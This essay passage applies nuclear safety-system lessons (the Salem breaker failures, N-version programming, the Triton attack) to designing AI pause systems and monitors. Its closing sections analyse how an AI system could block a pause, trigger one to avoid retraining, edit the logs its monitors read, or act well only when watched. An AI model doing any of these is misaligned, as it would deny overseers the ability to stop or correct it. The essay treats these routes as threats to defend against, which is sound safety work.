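The staff who reviewed the event also missed that the automatic trip had failed. The plant's computer had printed a timed list showing the automatic signal and then the breakers opening, as in a successful trip. The gap between them was more than three seconds, much longer than a breaker needs, but the reviewers checked only the order of events. Their procedures did not explicitly tell them to check the intervals. The plant told the NRC that the automatic trip had worked, and a manager approved a restart the next afternoon.

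At 12:21 a.m. on February 25, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator again fell too low, and both breakers again stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to *Reportable Occurrence 83-011/01T*, which Salem's general manager sent to the NRC (Midura, 1983). This time technicians found the fault within about two hours. When the NRC sent a bulletin to other plants that day, it still did not know whether the trip on February 22 had been manual or automatic. Salem's staff found the answer on February 26, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to recheck the printout.

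### The same part in both breakers

Salem's automatic signal went only to each breaker's undervoltage device, while the manual signal went to the shunt coil as well. When the current to the undervoltage coil stops, a latch should release a lever, which lifts a bar that opens the breaker. This design is fail-safe if power is lost, but friction can still keep the breaker closed. According to the NRC's later analysis of the two events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the latch had jammed in both breakers. The shunt coils opened the breakers in both events, although the plant's safety analysis had not relied on those coils to stop the reactor.

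In *Salem Restart Status Report*, Dircks (1983), the NRC's executive director for operations, listed dirt, wear, corrosion and lack of lubrication among the likely contributors to the failures. His staff thought the most probable cause was wear from frequent use, hastened by poor maintenance. The device also had little force to spare. Westinghouse rejected any new breaker whose bar took more than 31 ounces to lift, but one of Salem's needed 38, and the company had never set a minimum force for the lever that had to lift it. The exact mechanism is less certain, because somebody lubricated all but one of the failed devices soon after the second event, after which they worked, and the remaining one was damaged before the NRC's consultants could examine it.

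Both breakers had been neglected. Westinghouse had issued lubrication instructions in 1974, after a breaker of the same type failed at another plant, but Salem's managers said they had not known of them. The plant did have manuals that recommended regular maintenance, but nobody carried it out between 1976, when the breakers were installed, and January 1983.

That January, one of Salem 2's breakers stuck during a real trip, but the other opened and shut down the reactor, according to NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. In response, technicians serviced all of Unit 1's breakers. The Westinghouse representative who supervised them did not know about the lubrication instructions either, and the job received no quality review because the work order described it as unrelated to safety. Dircks lists corrosion from improper lubrication during this job as a possible cause of the failure of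 two Unit 1 breakers in February.

According to NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983), an NRC task force on the wider lessons of Salem estimated that trip breakers at US plants other than Salem failed about once in 1,000 demands. If that figure applies to each breaker and the two fail independently, both will stay closed about once in a million demands. At Salem, both stayed closed twice in about 50 hours. The beta-factor model's shared term represents this kind of common-cause failure, but here the failure happened in the breakers, after the vote. The sensors had detected the low water and the logic had sent the trip command. More sensors would not have helped, because the command would still have gone to the same two breakers.

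Breaker manufacturers had told the task force that their products' wide use in industry showed they were reliable. The NRC's staff pointed out that this experience was mostly with the shunt coil. The automatic signal never reached that coil, so most of the evidence did not apply to the automatic path.

### What the routine tests missed

Salem had tested its breakers often. Each month technicians tripped one of the two breakers through its undervoltage device, so each device was tested every two months. Every week they also operated the breakers through the shunt coils, the part that later worked. Both breakers had opened correctly in real trips on February 20, two days before the first failure.

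A device with an intermittent fault can pass tests like these. A device that sticks one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row, and a 2.5% chance of passing 35. Before Salem could restart, each new undervoltage device had to trip 25 times at Westinghouse and ten more times in its breaker. The utility's draft procedure would have accepted a device that failed, after further successful trips. The NRC's consultants objected that a single failure in the series showed a severe problem, and the staff agreed.

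Even 35 successes are weak evidence against rarer faults, because a device that fails once in 1,000 demands will pass all 35 tests about 97% of the time. The staff therefore also wanted measurements that could reveal a decline before the device failed. The lever's force had to be at least twice what the bar required, and technicians would compare the time the breaker took to open with earlier results.

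The new tests also covered more of the path. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* described a plan to test each undervoltage coil every 31 days with a simulated automatic signal from the protection logic, such as one for high pressure. But frequent use was the leading suspected cause of the breaker failure, so the NRC had the plant cut its weekly shunt-coil tests to one a month.

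A company could easily test an AI pause as incompletely as Salem tested its breakers. It might confirm every month that its monitors raise an alarm and that the voting software issues a command, the steps that worked at Salem, but never check that the command stops anything. An *end-to-end* test would send the command to a real training job and confirm that the job had stopped, using a measurement independent of the pause software, such as the power the machines draw. A pause that worked last month could still fail, because although software has no latch to wear out, it depends on access rights that can expire and on other programs that engineers keep changing. Timing each test would help here too, since a pause that takes longer every month may be close to failing.

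### The manual trip, and what it hid

The operators tripped the reactor on February 25 because they saw low water in a steam generator. They had also seen the trip alarm, but the task force found that they took it for a faulty indication. How likely an operator is to step in therefore depends partly on whether they believe the alarm.

At 12% power, the operators did not have to act very quickly. The NRC calculated that at full power with all feedwater lost, a manual trip within 30 seconds would have prevented any appreciable heating, and one within about 75 seconds would have prevented damage to the reactor. After about 90 seconds, the pressure could have passed 3,200 psi, enough to risk deforming valves that the emergency cooling needs. In its later analysis, the NRC estimated the chance of core damage at roughly one in 430 for each event, assuming that operators fail to trip a reactor by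 hand one time in ten. The estimate may be too pessimistic for these events, because the model was not adapted to a reactor at low power.

The manual trip had to open the same breakers, so a jammed bar would have blocked it too. The operators would then have had to cut power to the motor-generator sets, and their procedure sent someone to do this in a room two floors below, about a minute away. They could already have cut the power from the control room, but the plant only added that step to the procedure afterwards.

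Many stop buttons for an AI system would probably have the same limitation, or a worse one. If the button sends the same command to the same job-management software as the automatic pause, it adds a person's judgment but no separate path for stopping the work. A separate path would need its own access rights and another way to cut off the work, and the people on duty would have to practice using it.

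Before the failures, Salem's procedure called for a manual trip only when operators could see that the automatic one had not worked. The NRC's staff wanted operators to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the instruments showed a demand for a trip, and to investigate later. E. Epler, a consultant to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, thought this dangerous because it would conceal a failure of the automatic system, as had happened on February 22. W. Kennedy, of the staff, answered that operators should not be troubleshooting with the reactor at power. W. Kerr, who chaired the meeting, disagreed, saying that a shutdown has its own risks.

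Kennedy's argument is stronger as long as somebody checks afterwards which signal opened the breakers. Another consultant, W. Lipinski, suggested using the plants' event recorders to show that a particular safety path had worked. The logs of an AI pause would likewise need to record whether the automatic system stopped a job or a person stopped it a few seconds later. Otherwise each quick manual pause would be counted as a success for the automatic system.

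### The 1984 rule on failures to scram

Engineers call an ordinary upset combined with a failed trip an *anticipated transient without scram*. American regulators and the industry had argued since the late 1960s about how much protection reactors needed against it. When the NRC asked in 1981 for comments on three alternative rules, most of the 39 replies favored either no rule or the version a group of utilities had proposed. The rule was nearly finished when Salem's breakers stuck. According to NRC's *Item A-9*, the rule appeared in June 1984 as section 50.62 of the federal regulations on reactors.

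In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, the NRC's research director, Minogue (1983), gave the arguments for and against the rule. The argument against it was that existing trip systems met approved standards and had redundancy and some diversity, so perhaps the agency needed only to deal with badly run plants one at a time. But Salem had shown that a shared failure could defeat such a system, and a typical reactor had about ten upsets a year in which it might need to trip. Minogue recommended the rule and estimated that it would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million for the industry.

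The requirements depend on who made the reactor. Those from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must have a second scram system that can cut the power to the rods. Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's, need not have one, although the staff proposed it after the two failures. According to NRC's *Issue 115*, they must instead have equipment that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps independently of the reactor trip system. Once the turbine stops drawing steam, the water in the steam generators lasts longer, which limits the harm while the rods are still up, but the equipment does not insert the rods. In the NRC's full-power calculation for a typical Westinghouse plant, tripping the turbine after 30 seconds lowers the peak pressure from about 3,650 psi to 2,700, even if nobody ever trips the reactor. A separate NRC requirement dealt with the fault at Salem more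 directly by connecting the automatic signal to the shunt coil.

The rule also requires the added equipment to be diverse from the trip system and independent of it, from the sensor's output to the final device that acts. The two systems may therefore share a sensor, but not the voting logic or the relays that pass on its command. A second scram system must also have a separate means of interrupting the rods' power.

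Kerr had doubts about adding hardware. The task force blamed the failures on poor maintenance and management, yet its main remedy was a second scram system, and he asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" The staff replied that diversity addressed one aspect of the problem and that other programs would address the rest. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky doubted that the agency had found and resolved the underlying causes at Salem, even though it proposed a fine of $850,000. Kerr's objection is fair, since a plant that neglects one device may neglect two. Still, two devices of different design are less likely to fail at the same time for the same reason, and the diversity already inside Salem's breakers let the manual trip work despite the neglect.

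### What a second path costs

Many newer reactors have a more complete backup, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a *diverse actuation system*. The IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, from 2018, cites software as a major reason for having one, since every division of a digital protection system may run the same program. The backup can differ from the main system in its equipment, logic, input signals or development process. It often covers only some of the main system's functions, usually those for the more frequent upsets.

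Countries disagree about how different the backup must be from the main system, whether it may also be digital, and how strictly to classify it. The IAEA wants designers to avoid unnecessary complexity but acknowledges that nobody has defined how simple is simple enough. A backup as complicated as the main system would be hard to analyze for the faults it is meant to cover.

A backup can also shut down a plant that is operating normally, and the IAEA includes the probability of such false actuations among its criteria. As in any 1oo2 arrangement, the rates of false trips add. In the plant records described earlier, the protection system caused a trip about once in 36 reactor-years. If the backup did so once in 50, a figure chosen only for illustration, the two together would cause a trip about once in 21 reactor-years.

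Even a mediocre backup greatly reduces missed trips. If the backup fails once in 100 demands and shares only the rods and their drives with the main system, the estimate for Westinghouse reactors falls from 22 failures per million demands to about 1.4, of which 1.2 come from the rods and drives. Making the backup ten times more reliable would barely improve the total.

Designers can avoid some false trips by placing the backup's set point further from normal operation, so that it acts only after the main system should have acted. The backup then trips the reactor later in an emergency, and the designers have to show that the delay is safe. A backup for an AI pause could be similarly crude, responding only to one or two extreme readings and stopping the work through a mechanism separate from the main system's.

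## Experiments on whether separately built detectors fail independently

Copies of one program share its mistakes, so in the late 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would fail on about three inputs in a million.

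### 27 programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, taken from an anti-missile system, read a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed shared mistakes from all of them.

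Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed. The programs rarely failed. Six never did, the average one failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

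Some coincidences would happen even if the failures were independent. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. Using the failure rates from the experiment and assuming independence, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, but the actual number was ten times higher.

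To check that this was not luck, Knight and Leveson calculated how far the observed count K lay from the expected one, in standard deviations, for n inputs:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The standard deviation is about 11, so z is 100.5. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, keeping the programmers apart removes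 only some of the causes of shared failures.

### The dispute over the result

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming. He argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers" instead of the method he had developed. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His own group had built six programs and found few identical faults.

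Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. Some of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not reported a test of independence. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, which left them less room to write different programs.

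The best evidence against Avizienis's objection came from a NASA-led team that included one of his former students. The team tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The criticism about students is harder to dismiss, because all of these experiments used students. One Irvine participant with over ten years of professional experience shared failures with a Virginia student who had none, but that is a single case. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, and their programs were only a few hundred lines long.

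In their data, voting still reduced failures roughly 18-fold. A vote among three programs failed on average on about four inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly 40 times less often than it did.

### How nuclear regulators handle shared software faults

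Nuclear regulators avoid estimating how independent two programs are. The NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19, part of the *Standard Review Plan*, is the guidance reviewers use to assess common-cause failure in digital safety systems. The designer analyzes each accident in the plant's safety case assuming that a hidden defect has disabled every channel that shares the software. If the result is unacceptable, the plant needs another means of protection that the same defect is unlikely to affect. Designers can avoid the assumption for a component by showing, for example, that it contains enough internal diversity or is simple enough to test exhaustively.

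The guidance also covers false actuations, since a shared defect could start a safety function unnecessarily in all the redundant channels at once.

A 1994 report for the NRC on diversity in reactor protection systems distinguished six kinds: design, equipment, function, human, signal and software. Human diversity means different teams, and signal diversity means different measured quantities, as in a reactor that can trip on either low pressure or high neutron flux. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, different people wrote the 27 programs and every program read the same radar data, so the experiment had human and software diversity but no signal diversity. The programs also shared one specification, and a mistake in it could have spread to every version. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which had been through an earlier experiment.

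### Programs and answers from language models

Coding agents have made the 1986 experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29). Many programs made the same geometric mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

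Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The second figure overstates the benefit of voting, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. Any trio with at least two of them always had a correct majority, and 10,296 of the trios that never failed were of this kind.

Evidence from a wider range of tasks is less favorable to voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved only 44%. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

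A monitor's task, reading an AI agent's actions and deciding whether to raise an alarm, is closer to answering a question than to writing a program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Good models often agree because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

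| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. Agreement also rose with accuracy when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

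The random baseline probably exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A very plausible wrong option will lead models with little else in common to make the same mistake, and an error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested missed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions, but the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied widely from question to question. Plausible wrong answers still matter when designing a vote because they cause models to fail together, while answer-key errors only distort the measurement.

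Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity. In outline it is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is how often two models agree and C is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. The full version also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend, though the team did not establish what caused it.

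The same measure also works for two monitors that give yes-or-no answers. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If they were independent, both would miss 1% of attacks, and they would give the same answer on 82%. A κ of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, raises agreement to 87.4%. Both monitors then miss 3.7% of attacks, almost four times the rate under independence. Kim and colleagues' measure would not show this increase, because two yes-or-no monitors that are both wrong always give the same answer.

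Similarity between a monitor and the model it watches also matters. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

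These studies predate the current generation of models, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for an agent's activity logs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a more recent study of automated grading, also found correlated errors, in this case across two different kinds of AI judge. Using a vendor's higher tier of model did not remove the correlation. Shared training may explain it, but the judges could also have differed from the human raters because the raters followed unwritten conventions. The data could not distinguish between these explanations.

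### One monitor, run ten times

Running one monitor several times is the easiest way to get several votes. According to press accounts of Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, 40 simulated attacks each went through ten monitoring trials. The monitor never caught half of the attacks, and it caught eight every time.

The other 12 attacks must have been caught between one and nine times each. That puts the total between 92 and 188 catches in 400 trials, or an average catch rate of 23% to 47%. If every trial had an independent 23% chance of success, the number of attacks that escaped all ten would be

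40 × (1 − 0.23)¹⁰ ≈ 3.

A higher catch rate would leave even fewer, but the actual number was 20. Independent trials would also almost never catch the same attack ten times out of ten, yet that happened with eight attacks.

The likely explanation is that the attacks differed in how hard they were for this monitor to catch. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that shows why this matters, based on a model that two researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, developed for N-version programming in 1985. Ghanem applies it to one AI system that makes a mistake and another that should notice it, but it works equally well for two monitors. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that each monitor misses attack x, and the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both miss is

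average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. With two runs of the same monitor, a and b are identical, so attacks that are hard for the first run are equally hard for the second, and the covariance equals the variance in difficulty.

In the Anthropic example, if the average catch rate was 23%, one run would miss 77% of the attacks, and adding a second, independent run would reduce that to 59%. But if the 12 intermediate attacks were caught once each, two of the ten runs would both miss about 74%. An alarm triggered by a flag from any of the ten runs would catch only half of the attacks, compared with 93% if the runs were independent. A rule requiring two flags would catch no more than half, and probably somewhat fewer.

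In terms of the beta-factor model described earlier, attacks that every run missed accounted for between 65% and 94% of all misses, whereas the shared fraction for reactor sensors is typically a few percent. Some of those 20 attacks may have been very hard to catch rather than impossible, since an attack with a 5% chance of being caught per run would still escape all ten runs 60% of the time. The distinction makes little practical difference to a vote among a few runs.

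### What would make AI monitors diverse

Companies often describe their AI safety measures as layers that back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the layers failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, all ten fail in one out of ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in 10% of cases, so ten techniques protect no better than one.

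Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker system's judgments to train a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. For example, they could all fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be safe, or if judging an answer was not much easier than producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if safe behavior in training did not carry over to new situations.

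A better pair, in their analysis, is *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and *representation engineering*, which alters a model's internal activity directly. Early deception might make representation engineering fail, but debate could expose that deception. Representation engineering works under most of the conditions that might make debate fail. Bad generalization could still cause both to fail.

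Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their judgment and contains no estimates of how likely the conditions are. Some of the ratings are also unsettled. Iterated amplification is rated in their table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they describe both as possible in the text. They left out monitoring, but a designer could examine alarms in the same way by listing the conditions that would silence each one and looking for conditions that several alarms share.

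Ghanem divides what two AI systems can share into six parts: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A second monitor bought from another vendor has different training methods and a partly different ancestry, but it may still have learned from much of the same public text. If both monitors read the same activity log, neither can detect an action that the log omits.

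Training the models on different data would help with mistakes that come from what they have learned. Using different evidence would help more, particularly if one channel did not use a language model. A channel that counts network connections could not be misled by persuasive text in a transcript, though it would still have to be able to detect the same emergencies as the other channel. Using a different operator for each channel would protect against a fault or decision inside a company that turns off its own records. For instance, the company's gateway and its outside network provider could both record an agent's connections, with separate equipment and staff.

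Human reviewers are not automatically independent of the monitor either. Someone who reads its verdict before looking at the evidence may adopt its mistake, so Ghanem recommends asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the verdict.

Ghanem also proposes measuring how independent a monitor is from the model it watches by dividing the monitor's miss rate on that model's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted from an independent source. A ratio of one would suggest independence. If a monitor missed 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio would be 3, a sign that the monitor and the model share blind spots. Ghanem argues that companies should repeat the measurement whenever they update a model.

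Measuring independence directly gets harder as the monitors improve. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of attacks should both miss the same attack only once in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses are no more frequent than that, a company would need to run about 30,000 varied test attacks with no joint misses. With 40 attacks and no joint misses, it could only rule out a joint-miss rate above about 7%. Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

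## The 2017 Triton attack on a voting safety controller

The shared faults described so far were accidents, but in 2017 intruders deliberately created one in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers work separately from the plant's ordinary controls and stop a process when conditions become unsafe. They were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric. The intruders' software became known as *Triton*.

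American officials have not named the plant, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. One Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. According to CyberScoop, investigators looked for mechanical and engineering causes but not for an intrusion, and they concluded that the controller had malfunctioned.

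The plant restarted, then shut down again on August 4. As before, the engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant, but this time investigators also examined the computer network and found Triton. It had affected one controller in June and at least six in August. Each outage lasted about a week.

Triton was meant to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to run normally, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Disabling those systems would not by itself have caused an accident, but the plant would not have shut down automatically if something else went wrong. The intruders could have caused such a fault themselves, because they had also reached the ordinary controls. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the attack, told a conference that the worst case was explosions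 and a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide. The intruders' final aim is still unknown. E&E News's sources thought the intruders had not meant to cause the August shutdown and were keeping their access for later.

In October 2020, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on TsNIIKhM, a Russian government research institute, which it held responsible for building the tools used in the attack, as RFE/RL reported. In June 2021, a US grand jury charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The Department of Justice published the indictment in March 2022. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted.

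### Why the vote did not help

NRC's *Review of Triconex Corporation Topical Reports 7286-545* (2001) describes an earlier version of the controller. That version splits the signal from each sensor into three paths, one for each of three processors. The processors compare their readings, and if one differs, the other two outvote it. Each processor then runs the plant's safety program, and a second two-out-of-three vote decides the output.

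But all three processors run copies of the same program, which engineers write on one ordinary PC and load from there. If someone can change that program, all three processors will produce the same altered result, and it will pass the vote unanimously. The NRC's reviewers had pointed out that the identical hardware and software made a common-cause failure possible.

They also thought that a shared software failure was highly unlikely. More than 2,000 of these systems had run for over 100 million hours in total without failing to act when needed, so the true failure rate is probably below about three per 100 million hours. But that rate covers only accidental failures, so it can't be used to predict how often someone will break in. Most of those hours also presumably contained no emergency that would have tested the system. The reviewers did not accept the record as a substitute for diversity.

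The same product line is used in the nuclear industry. In April 2012 the NRC approved version 10, the version the refinery used, for applications such as reactor protection, according to Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10*. In a reactor, each redundant channel would have its own controller, isolated from the others, so the 2oo3 vote inside each controller would come before a vote among channels. This second vote protects against an intruder only if access to one controller does not give access to the others, and the intruders at the refinery had reached at least six controllers.

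The controller has a key switch on its front that a remote intruder cannot turn. In the normal position, the switch blocks changes to the program. E&E News reports that the intruders could alter only controllers whose switch was in the programming position. If the plant had kept every switch in the normal position, the intruders would also have needed someone on site to turn one.

The NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* shows how much this protection depends on each plant's practice. The draft approval of version 10 stated that an alarm sounds in the control room when the key is out of the normal position. The manufacturer corrected this, saying that the controller can provide such an alarm only if the plant programs it to. The draft also called for plants to prevent the programming PC from being connected during normal operation. At the manufacturer's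 request, the NRC changed "prevented" to "controlled through plant-specific procedures".

An AI company could face a similar problem if it ran four voting monitors from one code repository, because one bad update could disable all four. Installing each update on one monitor at a time, with a few days and a test in between, would give the company a chance to find the fault while the other three still worked. The delay would protect against honest mistakes as well as attacks, but it would slow urgent repairs.

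### Why the shutdown revealed the attack

The refinery's controllers shut it down because a check of their program code failed, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The check found a fault, not an intruder, but under the fail-safe design the fault was enough to trigger a shutdown. If the controllers had shown a warning and kept running, the staff might have replaced a part and the intruders might have kept their access. A fail-safe design therefore makes a hidden attack harder, because the attacker has to disable the protection without causing a fault that would trip the plant.

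The June shutdown gave the plant a chance to find the intruders two months earlier, but, as at Salem, the investigators did not examine the right evidence. The equivalent precaution for AI would be to treat any unexplained pause as possible tampering until someone has compared the software in every channel with a trusted copy stored elsewhere. Most such pauses would probably be ordinary faults, but the check would take perhaps only hours, and a company that skipped it could restart with its alarms disabled.

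The refinery was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake. If their change to the controller's software had caused no fault, it would not have triggered a shutdown. Routine checks of the installed software could still have found the change if they did not rely on data from the altered controller.

### How many channels an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker can make channels signal falsely or stay silent, and all the other channels work correctly. A k-out-of-N system can tolerate k − 1 false signals and N − k silent channels, so the attacker must falsify k channels to force a false trip or silence N − k + 1 to block a real one.

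| Rule | Channels needed to force a false trip | Channels needed to block a real trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3oo4 | 3 | 2 |

An attacker must falsify two channels to force a shutdown in a 2oo4 system and three to block one. These two numbers add up to one more than the number of channels, so changing the voting threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. Making both harder requires more channels. In a 3oo5 system, for example, each attack requires three falsified channels.

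An extra channel protects less against an attacker than against independent random failures. An attacker who has broken into one channel may find the second just as hard to break into, or may need almost no extra effort if the same method works again.

An attacker can also wait for maintenance. While a 2oo4 system has one channel in bypass, silencing two others is enough to block a trip. If technicians leave the channel tripped instead, a false signal from one other channel is enough to cause a trip. A company that widely announces its maintenance schedule would be telling potential attackers when they need to compromise fewer channels.

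The table assumes that the attacker cannot reach the equipment that counts the votes or carries out the result. At the refinery, the intruders reached the controller that counted the votes, so they did not have to falsify any sensors. If the command sent after the vote has only one path, a single successful attack on that path would also block it. Requiring a person to confirm the pause adds another target, since an attacker could block the pause by deceiving or delaying that person.

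### When several channels count as one

Channels that share an operator, a credential or a software supplier can fall to a single attack. Suppose that two of the four channels in a 2oo4 system use the same administrator password. Someone who steals it controls two votes and can force a pause alone. To block one, the thief needs only one more channel. The numbers fall further if more channels share the password:

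| Channels in a 2oo4 system | Separate attacks to force a pause | Separate attacks to block one |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 | 3 |
| Two share a password | 1 | 2 |
| Two pairs, each with its own shared password | 1 | 2 |
| Three share a password | 1 | 1 |
| All four share a password | 1 | 1 |

Three shared channels are therefore as bad as four, even though the fourth is completely separate. The refinery's 2oo3 controller had the same weakness. According to the first table, an attacker should have to falsify two channels to force or block a trip, but one change to the common program could do either.

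A designer has to repeat this count for everything the channels might share. If four organizations each run one monitor with their own staff and passwords, an attacker has to compromise two organizations to force a pause and three to block one. But if three of the monitors use a model from the same supplier, an attack on that supplier alone can force or block a pause. An attacker could also combine routes, for instance by stealing one organization's password and bribing an employee at another.

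### Who might falsify an AI alarm

A rival company might want to stop a competitor's training run, and in a 2oo4 system it could force a pause by triggering two channels. If one channel accepts reports from outside, the rival could supply one of the two votes with a convincing false report, without breaking into anything. The competitor would lose time to each forced pause, as the refinery lost about a week to each false trip, and repeated false pauses could persuade the staff to switch the system off.

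The developer of the AI system, by contrast, would want to block a pause if it would delay a product or lose customers. Blocking a pause takes three silent channels. Without falsifying any data, the developer could silence a channel it runs by raising the set point, leaving the channel in bypass or recording less in the logs. A developer that runs three of the four channels can block any pause alone, so it should run at most two, or N − k in general. A rival, or anyone a rival could easily influence, should control at most k − 1 channels, which is one here.

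An AI system might try to prevent a pause if being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. It too would then need to keep three of the four channels from tripping. It might sometimes try to trigger a pause instead, for example to interrupt training that would change its behavior, and would then need to trip only two. Unlike most attackers, the AI system produces much of the evidence the channels examine. If it can edit the activity log that all four channels read, or behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, it can keep every channel from tripping without attacking any of them. It may also have other ways to interfere with the channels if the company uses it to write or maintain the monitoring software.

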